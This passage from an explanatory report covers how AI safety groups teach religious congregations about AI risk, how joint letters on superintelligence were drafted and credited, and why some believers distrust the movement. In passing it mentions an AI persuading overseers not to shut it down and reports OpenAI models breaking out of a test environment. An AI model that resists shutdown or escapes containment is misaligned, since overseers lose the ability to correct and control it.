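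The launch statement of October 2025 added another subject, AI's power to persuade and manipulate. The Institute for Security and Technology said that these harms can disproportionately affect religious communities, but gave no evidence. Persuasion is a useful subject for a teacher because it bears on both present harms and extinction. A chatbot can already influence what a teenager believes, and a much more capable system would be harder to control if it could talk its overseers out of switching it off.

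### What the pilots showed

AI and Faith and IST name seven of the eight local partners that tried out the materials. Lake Avenue Church, Reflection Church and the Uncommon Voices Collective are in Pasadena. Gateway City Church is in San Jose, although the original plan was to use churches in Southern California. The Muslim partners are Lighthouse Mosque in Oakland, Zaytuna College in Berkeley and the IMAN Center in Kirkland, near Seattle.

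The recommended time is one to two hours for each Christian unit and an hour and a half to two hours for each Muslim one, based partly on feedback from the pilots and partly on what each community is used to. The full Christian course therefore takes five to ten hours, and the Muslim course seven and a half to ten. The pilots also showed that groups in a good discussion may want to go on longer, which suggests that people were interested. It is unclear how many people took part or whether they understood the problem of controlling AI any better afterward.

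These sites were also easier than most. IST chose regions where large religious communities live near major technology companies, so a group there probably includes someone who works with software. Jawad Khaki of the IMAN Center sits on the project's steering committee, and AI and Faith and IST list him among the project's experts, so at least one partner had a stake in its success. A small rural congregation like Hutchinson's in Orangeburg might need a whole session on what a language model is. The two organizations hope to expand to other regions and religions, which will be a harder test of the project.

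### The Alliance's handbook and eight-week study

The Alliance for Secure AI has written more directly for pastors. Its handbook offers a model policy for a church's own use of AI, sermon starters and a closing blessing. Its eight-week small-group study, *Creatures at the Threshold*, combines Scripture, activities and discussion. The Alliance describes the study as being about "discipleship, worship, and obedience in the age of AI." That sounds like a course on how a Christian should live with AI, in which whether anyone can control the technology is at most a minor topic.

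The same draft page opens with the claim that companies are building AI too fast to ensure that it respects human dignity. People worried about chatbots and people worried about superintelligence could both share this concern. The draft still has a placeholder for a New York Times quotation, so the Alliance may have changed the wording since.

The Alliance for Secure AI tells hesitant pastors that they need no technical knowledge, and that some members joined without knowing what an LLM was. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) In its invitation to the coalition's first online meeting, the Alliance promised to explain "what's at stake" and what the AI safety community was already doing. The invitation lists dignity, work, truth and community, so a pastor who has never heard of an LLM would have no reason to expect extinction to come up, though a reader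 who knows the AI safety community would.

### What churches already teach

Churches are also writing their own materials. CBN News' *AI Starting to Replace Christian Community and Spirit-Led Sermon Prep?* describes two free guidebooks from the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission. They discuss AI's uses in medicine, warn pastors about letting it prepare their sermons, and advise young Christians to put down the phone and meet in person. RaShan Frost, the commission's research director, spoke of suicides and "unbiblical community" among people who talk to chatbots. Frost thinks that machines people can treat as persons are "the end goal of artificial intelligence." Readers would not learn from that remark that the companies racing to build AGI have a much larger goal.

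In Britain, the AI Christian Partnership, to which the extinction skeptic John Wyatt belongs, tested its guidelines with ten churches from four denominations in March and April 2026. Its founder, Chris Goswami, said in Christian Today's *We don’t want to lose the Holy Spirit* that the churches consistently thanked the group and said they needed the conversation. But people often thank those who help them for free, and the feedback doesn't show what the churches learned. Evangelical Focus' *Artificial Intelligence is not just another resource* reports that the guidelines encourage churches to use AI agents to plan events and summarize meetings, and allow AI in early theological research as long as it doesn't replace reflection and prayer.

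Goswami expects that the biggest pastoral task of the next two to five years may be supporting people whose jobs AI has severely disrupted. He also expects new jobs to replace the old ones eventually, as he says happened in the industrial revolution.

A safety organization that teaches only about chatbots and jobs is therefore offering churches something they can get from their own denominations, which know them better. It has more to add about controlling AI, where its staff are more likely to have expertise that a pastor lacks. But the churches' own guides show what their members want to talk about, and a teacher who ignores those topics may soon lose the audience.

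### Loneliness, children and lost work

Pastor Michael Grayston held a discussion of AI risks at his church, LifeFamily Austin, in November 2025. It touched on the growing number of teenagers who use AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Grayston told Chow he fears that a person in a crisis will turn to the AI because it is easier and friends don't have to know, find it even easier the next time, and become "more and more isolated."

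Any youth leader could recognize this story, and a church can offer an obvious remedy, its own company. Grayston, who started with loneliness, is also the pastor the Alliance chose as the "founding voice" of its clergy coalition. Chow doesn't report that the Alliance had any role in the discussion at his church.

Father Michael Baggot, who teaches in Rome and advises the makers of a Catholic chatbot, has a more painful reason to start with present harms. Chow reports that he has counseled Megan Garcia, whose teenage son, Sewell Setzer, fell in love with a chatbot and took his own life in 2024. Baggot also objects to the industry's plan to replace workers. He told Chow that, in Catholic teaching, people grow and form ties with one another through work, so paying them to stay home would not make up for its loss.

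Some churches have not yet begun to discuss even these harms. At the Athens summit in May 2026, the Rev. Jeanette Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition said that chatbots disproportionately harm Black and Brown children, and that it was "baffling to me that we're not talking about this." Tim Schultz of the 1st Amendment Partnership described a knowledge gap among pastors, according to Deseret News (2026). Harm to children would therefore be new material for some congregations too, but they would still grasp it faster than an argument about machine goals because they already know the children in their own communities.

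### The case against starting with present harms

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, has faced the same choice. The argument for starting with present harms is that people will listen to someone who talks about jobs, deepfakes or the concentration of power, and will be more willing to hear about extinction once they have agreed on those issues and begun to act.

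One campaigner at PauseAI used to believe that people who joined a campaign to pause AI for any reason might later come to share the fear of extinction. The campaigner compared this to veganism, where some people give up animal products for the sake of the environment and later come to care about the animals as well. After thinking about it for about a year there, the campaigner decided that this belief was wrong, for two reasons.

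The first reason was that recruitment on other grounds had been harder than expected. The organizers of a Facebook group of about 80,000 people opposed to AI-made art agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The campaigner admits not knowing why. The second reason was that success would have taken the movement in the wrong direction, toward people whose main concern was something else.

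The campaigner now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does, while still addressing current events. The group protested against Google DeepMind over what it saw as a breach of safety commitments made at an international summit in Seoul. The alleged breach drew people to the protest, where the signs, speeches and comic sketch all gave extinction as a main reason to care.

The recruitment evidence is weak. A post in a Facebook group competes with everything else on the page, and many members never see it. The campaigner also doesn't report what happened when PauseAI raised extinction with the same artists, who might have ignored that too. A congregation is a different audience, because its members know the person inviting them and may spend ten hours in a room together.

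The second reason is stronger, as the comparison with veganism helps to show. Someone who gives up meat for the climate has already done what an animal-rights campaigner wants, and could adopt the campaigner's reason without changing what they do. But a mother who wins age limits on chatbots can feel that she has succeeded and stop there, even though nobody has slowed the race to AGI, which is what someone worried about superintelligence wants.

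### Three possible orders

| What comes first | What the teacher gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone knows the main concern from the start, and those who stay have accepted that it is worth discussing | Doubters leave early, and beginners can't yet judge the argument |
| Present harms | Listeners can add their own experience, and the church can help at once | The group may solve the smaller problem and stop, or feel tricked when the subject changes |
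| The race between companies | One explanation covers much of both | Some harms have other causes, and some listeners think the race is a reason to hurry |

An organization that expects AGI within a few years has good reason to begin with extinction, since it can't spare eight weeks for preparation. This order may also suit a congregation with many engineers, who already know how companies train these systems. But most groups would need to learn what an AI system is and how it gets its goals before they could judge whether one might escape control. If they hear the conclusion before they can follow the reasoning, they have to accept it on trust or reject it on instinct.

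Starting with the race between AI companies is probably the best choice for a course of several weeks. Suppose a company wants to spend a year testing a companion chatbot on a small group of teenagers. A rival releases one immediately and takes the customers, so the careful company releases its own early. The same pressure can lead a company to train a more powerful model before it knows how to control the last one. A class that understands why the chatbot was released early already understands the first step of the extinction argument, so the course can move on to extinction without changing the subject.

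Some religious leaders have already made the connection. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology, told Chow that many found the push to develop AI as fast as possible "really concerning." Baggot also complains that the industry puts speed before safety, especially the safety of children. John Litzler of the Baptist General Convention of Texas quoted Jesus' question about what it profits a man to gain the world and lose his soul, and applied it to the country as well as to each person in it. A teacher can also point to the company heads' own calls for a slowdown, which Christian reported in September 2026.

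Lutz also said the leaders felt their communities were "being left behind," which may mean they want more AI, not slower development. Pastor Lacey in Brooklyn has the same worry and wants more AI because of it.

The order can mislead here, because problems with a shared cause may still need different remedies. A pause on AGI wouldn't help the lonely teenager in Austin, because today's companion apps would stay on his phone. A strict law on those apps could protect him without slowing the race to AGI. Job losses don't depend on a race, since a careful company with no rivals could still sell software that replaces clerks. Hutchinson in South Carolina accepts that there is a race with China and concludes that America should try to win it.

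The race explains why companies hurry, but the later steps need their own evidence. A chatbot that keeps a teenager talking may be doing what its makers wanted, so it is a poor example of a system with goals nobody chose. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, which is a better example. Even that doesn't show that such a system could kill everyone, and the teacher should say so without waiting for someone in the group to object.

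### A five-session plan

A course in this order could fit into the five units that AI and Faith and IST use. The plan below is invented.

1. State the whole aim of the course, then discuss companion chatbots. Ask why a company might release one before knowing what it does to a lonely fifteen-year-old.
2. Discuss work, and what the group's own tradition teaches about its value. Ask which losses a guaranteed income would not repair.
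3. Explain the race. Divide the group into two companies that must each choose, in secret, whether to test their product or release it, and let them play several rounds.
4. Explain how developers train a system, why its goals may differ from theirs and why some researchers expect extinction. Spend at least a quarter of the time on the reasons to doubt this, including the belief that God would not allow it.
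5. Take up three decisions separately: protection for children, help for workers and limits on the most powerful AI. Members may support any of them without the others.

Unless the last session separates the decisions, a group that began the course by discussing harms to children may treat support for a pause as part of caring about children. Separating them also lets the organization see how many people it persuaded on each issue. If twenty people want protection for children and only three want limits on AGI, it knows it persuaded three people about AGI.

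### When starting with present harms becomes a bait and switch

The Dossier names the IST curriculum in its attack on safety groups and claims that their "theological packaging varies entirely by audience" while the agenda stays the same. Any good teacher adapts material to the audience. A Muslim group should study AI with the Qur'an and a Christian group with the Bible, and the two courses differ openly. The charge would be serious only if the safety groups used the packaging to hide an aim that participants would have wanted to know about.

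Outreach is a bait and switch if the organizers hide their aim and use people to advance it without their knowledge. A speaker from a safety organization who gives parents an evening talk on companion apps, says who employs her and keeps to the subject has not deceived them, even if she believes in extinction risk and leaves it for another evening. An eight-week course advertised as a study of discipleship would be a bait and switch if it used its seventh week to recruit for a ban on superintelligence, even if every word in it were true. Collecting names under the heading of human dignity and later presenting them to Congress as support for stopping AGI would be worse, because the signers might not find out in time to object.

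Nothing suggests that the Alliance has done either of these things, and it doesn't take up present harms only to win over churches. The *Alliance for Secure AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki records that the group has criticized Meta and OpenAI over harms to children, and that in March 2026 it launched JobLoss.ai, which tracks job cuts in which AI is a stated factor. A group that campaigns publicly on these issues can fairly raise them with a pastor.

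The Alliance is less careful about policy. Its draft page tells pastors that the coalition is about human dignity, "not a policy alignment," and invites them to join a list of signatories. But the Alliance has opposed both a federal moratorium on state AI laws and Trump's December 2025 executive order on the same subject. Pastors could easily agree with those positions, but they should know about them before signing. The Alliance could fix this by listing its positions beside the sign-up form and promising to ask members again before using their names to support any of them.

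AI and Faith and IST do better on disclosure, because they name FLI as a funder and include control and alignment in the announced plan. But a participant who has never heard of FLI will not learn from its name that it opposes building superintelligence until someone can control it. The facilitator has to explain that to the whole group, not just the pastor, because the participants are the ones giving up their evenings.

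### What to say in the first session

A facilitator could state the aim in under a minute. This version, also invented, fits the plan above:

> We'll start with chatbots and our children, and then talk about work. In the fourth week we'll look at a bigger claim, that companies may soon build AI nobody can control and that it could kill us all. The group that paid for this course takes that claim very seriously and wants limits on the most powerful AI. I'm not sure what I think. You don't have to agree with any of it, and nobody will use your name without asking you.

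The facilitator should change "I'm not sure" if it isn't true. A facilitator who is convinced of the danger but pretends to be undecided is still deceiving participants, even if the course itself is honest.

Some people will hear "kill us all" and not come back, including a few who might have accepted the argument by the fourth week. That loss matters to an organization that thinks time is short. But participants would find out about the organization's concern with extinction anyway, from a search for the funder's name or from an article like the one in The Dossier. Their pastor would then have to explain why he hadn't told them, and he would still see them every Sunday even if the organization moved on to another town.

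Stating the aim first also makes the order of topics matter much less. The PauseAI campaigner wants the risk of extinction stated openly, and Grayston's teenagers need help with loneliness now. A teacher who mentions extinction in the first minute can spend the rest of that session on children, and the next one on work, without misleading anyone.

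## Drafting and circulating joint letters

Safety organizations value joint letters because a president or a journalist can read one in a few minutes and see which leaders support it. Everyone who signs a letter endorses the same words, so the exact wording matters, as does who chose it.

### The evangelical letter to President Trump

On May 21, 2025, the Rev. Johnnie Moore and the Rev. Samuel Rodriguez, evangelical ministers with ties to President Trump, released an open letter to him, *Christianity in the Age of AI*. Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, founded a public relations firm and served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign. Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's first inauguration, as TIME's Perrigo reported in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

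Other early signatories included Doug Clay, the general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, the president of the American Association of Christian Counselors. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* reported about a dozen signatories at the launch, and Fox News counted 18 a week and a half later. By January 2026 there were 32. At least nine of them belong to Rodriguez's organization or the Assemblies of God, so the support is narrower than the number of signatories suggests.

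The signatories' one firm request was for Trump to convene an advisory council, or assign an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They wanted people of faith, ethicists and others without a mainly commercial motive to take part. They also hoped the government was keeping hostile actors from using AI against Americans. They did not ask for a law, a safety test or a pause.

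### What each side gained

The signatories praised Trump, calling him "the AI President" and writing that he led the world "by Divine Providence." They also supported the main aim of his AI policy, writing that America must win the AI race and that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down.

The letter's signatories addressed the safety movement's concerns mainly in one sentence, favoring AI tools for medicine and other practical uses, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control." They also warned of "potential peril" as AGI approaches. They never used the word "extinction," although they quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility that AI ends the world.

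Moore seems to believe both "We must win" and the sentence about machines, although the combination looks like a trade in which FLI accepted the first in return for the second. He told The Christian Post that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist." He wanted America and its allies to "dominate this new age," and he blamed "bad, paranoid policy" for holding back American nuclear power for 30 years. In an AFP story that Business Report published as *Pope's call to tame AI sets tone for Christian leaders* (2025), he said that the present risk was "way too high to be tolerable."

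Moore had gone further two years earlier. When FLI called for a six-month pause in March 2023, he said "I think we ought to pause" and that he was joining his voice with Elon Musk's (Hallowell 2023, *'Doomsday Clock' Ticks*). Even then he described himself as a supporter of faster AI, and he thought a pause was safe because America was far enough ahead.

Neither article gives his reason for dropping the call for a pause. He may have thought by 2025 that America's lead had shrunk, in which case he could drop it without changing his principles. He may also have judged that Trump would not read a letter asking him to slow down. FLI helped circulate a letter that was weaker than what one of its lead signatories had said on his own.

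### Whether the two halves are consistent

The two halves are compatible if the race is to build useful tools. America could try to lead in medical AI and still refuse to build a machine it couldn't control. But Perrigo reports that Trump sees it as a race to reach AGI before China, and the signatories don't say which race they mean. If they mean the race to AGI, the two halves conflict unless someone learns to control AGI in time.

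Suppose Trump's advisers told him that China would build an uncontrollable machine within a year unless America built one first. The signatories' claim that "there is no alternative" to winning would imply that he should build it, but their sentence about machines would imply that he shouldn't. They write that victory must not come "at any cost," which suggests that restraint should prevail, but they leave the president to decide where that limit lies.

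The safety movement's argument that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control would have connected the two halves. One more sentence could have made that point without criticizing Trump.

With the letter as written, a White House official could quote "We must win," appoint a few pastors to a council and truthfully claim to have done what the signatories asked, without limiting any AI system. A senator who wanted limits could quote the sentence about machines and point out that it came from Trump's own supporters. The official's task is easier because the signatories requested a council but didn't request any action on the machines. Any company could also easily answer the letter by claiming to know how to control what it builds.

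Press coverage split in much the same way. Fox News led with the praise for Trump and reported the call to win the race. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter, *One Big Beautiful Bill...banning state AI laws?!* (2025), quoted the sentence about machines and described the council, but left out "We must win" and the refusal to slow down. FLI's subscribers would have thought the letter was much closer to FLI's position than it was.

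### Who wrote the letter and how it spread

Moore launched the letter at the Catholic University event, where Will Jones moderated a panel of Moore, Max Tegmark and Suhail Khan, a Microsoft adviser on religious freedom. FLI representatives shared the letter with journalists, according to Perrigo, and The Christian Post interviewed Moore the day before the launch. The letter is on FLI's website, with a form for new signatories. Moore and Rodriguez also planned to deliver it to the White House.

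None of these accounts identifies who wrote the letter. Fox News credits Moore and Rodriguez with leading the effort, and the Future of Life Institute calls the letter Moore's.

Some of the wording sounds like Moore. The signatories describe religion as "compounding wisdom over the centuries," and he used the same phrase when he spoke to AFP, though he may have picked it up from the finished letter. He founded a public relations firm and could have written an open letter without help. But the sentence about machines makes the same distinction between helpful tools and AGI that Tegmark had asked the Catholic Church to make seven months earlier. Moore may have written the letter with suggestions from FLI, or FLI may have written a draft that he revised.

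Perrigo was the only one of the four reporters to mention FLI. People who read about the letter on Fox News, in The Christian Post or in AFP's story would have thought evangelical leaders had acted alone.

### The appeal to Pope Leo

The drafting of the September 2025 appeal is much better documented because a participant described it in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025). The Vatican's Fratelli Tutti Foundation began the project after Leo's election. Riccardo Luna, an Italian journalist, invited the experts and coordinated the group, which worked for about 100 days. The group first met online, then went through the text line by line in the Vatican. Members argued over adjectives, commas and the meaning of "superintelligence."

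The result, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, addresses superintelligence under the second of its eleven principles. It also opposes legal rights for AI, killing by autonomous weapons, monopolies and environmental damage, and calls for a binding treaty and a right to live without AI. This breadth probably made it easier for Tegmark to agree on a text with digital rights activists, who had other priorities.

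The appeal asks for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "clear and broad public consent," though FLI's own summary describes the appeal as calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence." The appeal is stricter than the May letter, because a company can't meet the conditions by vouching for itself. But it doesn't say who would decide that scientists or the public had agreed.

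The appeal is religious mainly in its setting and addressee. A copy titled *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists 18 drafters, most of them researchers, entrepreneurs and activists. Father Paolo Benanti, the scientific coordinator, is the only one identifiable as clergy. The participant who wrote for LeggeZero calls the appeal the work of "secular scientists, experts, entrepreneurs, activists, and lawyers."

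The drafters met in the Vatican at the invitation of a Vatican foundation, and Pope Leo was one of the people they addressed. He did not sign, so it would be wrong to report that the Vatican demanded a ban on superintelligence. FLI's newsletter has since announced a visit with Leo, which is also not an endorsement.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its own call, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025. The statement is only about 30 words long. FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), names three religious signatories: Moore, Benanti and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. FLI's website now dates the press release to March 2026.

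Kim and Moore also signed the joint statement on AI ethics in Rome, on the same day according to Deseret News. Christian Daily reports that the Christian and Jewish leaders there included a "collective moral red line" on superintelligence in the statement. The three texts set very similar conditions.

| Text | What must happen before anyone builds superintelligence | Organizer | Religious figures |
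|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to Pope Leo, September 12 | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably," and clear public consent | Fratelli Tutti Foundation | Benanti |
| Rome joint statement, October 22 | Agreement that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public" | American Security Foundation | Kim, Moore and other Christian and Jewish leaders |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 22 | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably," plus strong support from the public | FLI | Moore, Kim and Benanti |

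The first and third texts share eleven words in a row, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Tegmark helped draft the first and his organization released the third, so he could have carried the wording from either one to the other. The organizers in Rome could have taken the idea from the September appeal, which was already public. Each text shares at least one signatory or drafter with another, but a legislator who saw all three might think that three religious or scientific bodies had reached the same conclusion separately.

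The three religious signatories didn't all want the same thing from the October Statement. Moore repeated the May letter's sentence about machines almost word for word, leaving out "We must win," and added that creating superintelligent machines was "immoral" and "completely unnecessary," which is a reason never to build them, whatever scientists agree. Kim warned against racing ahead "without clear and morally informed parameters," but someone who hopes to see superintelligence built carefully could say the same. Benanti had told AFP in May that the Vatican did not want to hold back progress, which is compatible with a ban on superintelligence alone.

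Moore had been working with FLI for months, so his signature is better evidence about him than about the religious right, though Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* treats it as further evidence of strong concern there. FLI also deliberately sought conservative signatories. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the organizers included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck among the signatories to appeal to Trump's movement.

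### Writing the first draft

If a safety organization writes the first draft, it can describe the danger precisely, but the signatories may not be able to defend the letter. A pastor's draft will sound like him but may lose the technical point. A group like Luna's can avoid both problems if it has 100 days and members willing to argue over small details of the text.

A joint letter may show signs that someone other than its signatories wrote it. One is a technical definition that appears almost unchanged in letters from supposedly separate groups. The Rome signatories defined superintelligence as AI that can "outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks," and FLI's press release has nearly the same definition. Another sign is a signatory who can only repeat the text when a reporter asks about it. Moore did more than that, giving The Christian Post his own list of dangers, including weapons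 and the disruption of office work.

Drafters also have to check their quotations. The May signatories quoted Altman as saying "but along the way, we'll see lots of great companies." AFP dates the remark to 2015, which the signatories did not mention, and gives its ending as "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." The two versions mean nearly the same thing, but an official who wanted to dismiss the letter could start by pointing out that it misquotes a ten-year-old remark.

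### Deciding what to concede

An organizer can safely give way on tone, praise and the order of topics. FLI loses little, for example, by letting a pastor express admiration for Trump. Accepting a sentence that contradicts the letter's main request is much riskier, and "There is no alternative. We must win" comes close to contradicting it.

A shorter text needs fewer concessions. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his group limited its extinction statement to one sentence partly because people might object to small details in a longer statement. But, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out, company heads could sign the statement without limiting what they did next. FLI's October Statement is nearly as short but contains a demand. It doesn't mention China, Trump or job losses, so Bannon and Susan Rice,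 Barack Obama's national security adviser, could both sign it.

A reader can judge whether an organizer has conceded too much by considering what would change if the recipient granted all the letter's requests. Trump could have granted every request in the May letter while companies kept racing to build superintelligence, but a government could not have granted the September appeal's requests without that race stopping.

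### Checking who signed

Someone should check that each signatory is a real person who agreed to sign and holds the post listed, and whether they are signing for themselves or for an organization. The open form on the May letter makes this difficult. The letter begins "We, Christian leaders of the USA," but not all of its signatories fit that description. By January 2026 they included a retired Church of England vicar, the founder of a French website, and a man who described himself only as a "Christian and father."

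The Leiden Declaration, a statement about AI in research, has 4,440 signatories and marks some of their names "verified email." This check is a useful minimum, but it shows only that someone controls the address. A bishop's assistant could pass it, and so could someone falsely claiming to be a bishop.

Whether a leader speaks for his organization is harder to find out and matters more. Clay's title appears on the May letter, but nothing there indicates that the Assemblies of God voted on it. Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed two statements on superintelligence in October 2025, and the association issued its own policy statement on AI about a year later, according to Mint's *AI has a god problem*. Until then, a careful writer would have said that the association's president supported the ban, not that evangelicals did.

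Titles can also exaggerate a signatory's importance. Transformer called Benanti the "Pope's AI advisor" and FLI's press release called him a "Papal AI Advisor," while his colleague in LeggeZero called him a former adviser to Pope Francis. The first two descriptions could make readers think Leo had approved the Statement through him.

The October Statement had 71,390 signatures on its website, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the total doesn't show how many clergy signed. FLI put "Faith Leaders" in the headline of its press release. Its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, sorted prominent signatories into scientists, business leaders, AI company staff, artists, and political and media figures, with no category for religious leaders. FLI apparently considered religious names more important for the press than for its own supporters.

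### Keeping the text and its credits intact

A letter should have one dated official copy, because other people will repost it and make changes. Even a small change can matter. In the text of the September appeal that LeggeZero published, and in *Fraternity in the age of AI*, the appeal requires scientific consensus that development "will be done safely." In the copy with the list of drafters, the wording is "can be done safely." A careless company could satisfy the second version if scientists agreed that a more careful company could do it safely.

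That copy also lists the musician will.i.am as a drafter, but LeggeZero lists him among those who endorsed the appeal after its publication. It is best to compare a letter found on an unfamiliar website with the organizer's copy before quoting it.

A catalog record can omit the organizer of a joint letter. The Ethics and Public Policy Center named the American Security Foundation as the organizer of the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025). But a catalog at Calvin University credits the statement to "Jewish & Christian religious leaders" and lists the publisher as "Vatican/Rome Summit on AI Ethics." A student who relied on the catalog would not learn about the foundation and might think the Vatican had published the statement.

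Supporters' posts can also make a coordinated campaign look spontaneous. *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, a page for supporters of the October Statement, offers ready-made posts and a template to which organizations can add their logos. If fifty churches posted the same sentence in one week, readers would have reason to check whether it came from a page like this before concluding that each church had written it independently.

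### Naming the organizer

FLI has disclosed its part in these letters to very different degrees. It names itself as the organizer in the press release for the October Statement, but on the signing page it appears only in a contact email address. Transformer told its readers that FLI organized the Statement and also funds Transformer's publisher. The page with the May letter names no organizer. ARI's website similarly hosts the Word & Wisdom Coalition's letter on preemption, but hosting a letter doesn't show who wrote it.

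Sometimes the organizer signs too. FLI's logo appears on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) beside those of Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. This is better than leaving FLI out, but it makes FLI look like one supporter among many. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that Tegmark helped coordinate the whole project. The logos also don't show that FLI funds the Institute for Family Studies, whose logo comes first.

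Knowing who hosts a joint letter, and who advises the host, can help officials judge whether similar warnings are independent. In March 2025 FLI sent the White House its advice on AI policy, Van Beek's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* (2025), which disclosed that Musk had funded FLI's first research grants and was still an external adviser. Ten weeks later the evangelical leaders wrote to Trump and cited the warnings of "our friend Elon Musk." An official who read both could have thought that FLI, a group of pastors and Musk had raised the same alarm independently, but FLI was hosting the pastors' letter and Musk was advising FLI.

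A short note under the signatures would prevent this. The organization in this one is invented:

> The Alder Institute, which wants limits on superintelligence, proposed this letter, wrote the first draft and runs this website. The signatories revised the text. They speak for themselves unless the list gives the date their organization voted to sign.

Some officials would take a letter less seriously if it included a note disclosing the organizer's role, and some pastors would refuse to sign it. But leaving the note out does not keep that role secret for long. Perrigo reported FLI's role in the evangelical letter when the letter came out, and anyone who opened it could see whose web address it was on. An organizer who expects the note to deter too many pastors from signing should find out what they object to before sending the letter, because a reporter may soon ask them about the organizer's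 role.

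## Why some believers see the safety movement as alien or as a rival religion

Believers who keep their distance from the AI safety movement mostly have one of four complaints: its members are secular people who live unlike them, its ethics conflict with theirs, it is itself a religion, or they can't tell it apart from the companies building AI. Knowing who wrote and paid for a joint letter may not resolve any of these complaints. Each needs its own answer, since hiring a Baptist, for example, doesn't resolve a disagreement about utilitarianism.

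### A mostly secular movement

The best figures on religion in the safety movement come from surveys of effective altruists, a group that partly overlaps with it. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, reports that about 80% of its 3,567 respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. The share was almost the same in the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, which also gave a count for each religion. The table compares those counts with Pew's estimates for the world.

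| | Respondents in 2018 | Share of respondents | Share of world population in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheist, agnostic or non-religious | 1,883 | 80% | 24% |
| Christian | 209 | 9% | 29% |
| Buddhist | 79 | 3% | 4% |
| Jewish | 41 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Muslim | 7 | 0.3% | 26% |
| Hindu | 4 | 0.2% | 15% |

Only 11 of the 2,365 people counted were Muslim or Hindu, although about 40% of the world's people are. The comparison is a little unfair, because effective altruism developed in Britain and the United States, where Muslims and Hindus are small minorities. The figures are also getting old. A reader of the 2024 survey who asked for the breakdown by religion was told that the question might go into a later survey. Nobody has published such a survey of the staff at FLI or the Alliance for Secure AI.

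A conservative congregation may object more to the movement's politics than to its atheism. About 77% of the 2022 respondents leaned left and 2.9% leaned right. One reader who commented on the survey thought Christian conservatives would never adopt the movement's ideas under its name and would need a "totally separate cultural infrastructure," probably built by people like themselves. Another reader said AI risk might be an exception, because a catastrophe would harm "family, tribe, and nation" equally. Someone who cares mainly about family and country therefore has as much reason to fear it as someone who cares about strangers.

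FLI itself complains of an "unrepresentative secular elite" in AI, so an imam could fairly ask how representative FLI's own leaders are.

Some Christians do belong to the movement. Effective Altruism for Christians once estimated that effective altruism had about 390 Christians. In its survey, 41% of respondents lived in Britain and 25% in the United States, and the largest group of Christians, 29%, belonged to the Church of England. Many of them might still seem unfamiliar to a Southern Baptist. Christians for Impact, a British charity that gives career advice, has written a guide to AI risk with sections on "problematic motivations" and on objections.

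*Simulating Religion* (Plough, 2018) is one Christian's account of the rationalist community, whose members did much of the early thinking about AI risk. The community is a network of people, centered on the San Francisco Bay Area, who try to reason more accurately. The essay opens by admitting that Christians mostly dislike tech culture and picture its young workers as pleasure-seekers loyal only to their employers. It grants that there are good reasons for this view but argues that the view is incomplete.

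Believers have to take much of what a safety organization says about superintelligence on trust, and people tend to trust those who share their way of life. An atheist can be right about a machine, just as a surgeon can be skilled whatever his religion. But a believer who may never ask about her surgeon's religion can still check his record.

An organization can hire believers, as FLI did with Brian Boyd, but it should also give them the power to block some of its work. If a Catholic employee says that a draft letter misuses Church teaching and the letter goes out anyway, a bishop would be right to conclude that the employee was hired for show. Secular staff can help by saying that they are secular. A bishop is unlikely to mind working with an atheist, but he may well mind learning later that the atheist talked of "stewardship" only to appeal to him.

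### Counting lives, and rules that no count can override

Supporters of the movement's aims, as well as opponents like The Dossier, object to its ethics, mostly to its utilitarianism. Gerrit Gong, the Latter-day Saint apostle, said that utilitarian algorithms cannot speak for our most treasured values. A reader who commented on the 2022 survey suggested that a difference in ethics might also explain the movement's politics, because liberals tend to judge acts by their results and conservatives by character or duty.

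Most religious traditions, unlike utilitarians, hold that some acts are wrong however much well-being they produce. In Romans 3:8, for example, Paul rejects doing evil so that good may come. Religious believers and utilitarians still usually agree on AI policy, since neither group thinks a company may risk everyone's life for profit.

Religious believers and utilitarians can disagree about which campaign tactics are acceptable. Suppose a campaigner is sure that a false story about an AI company would win a vote in Congress, and that the resulting law would save millions of lives. A strict utilitarian has to weigh the lie against the lives saved, including the chance that someone exposes it, while a believer who thinks lying is always wrong would reject it whatever the benefit. A pastor therefore has good reason to ask which view a campaign's leaders hold before he endorses it.

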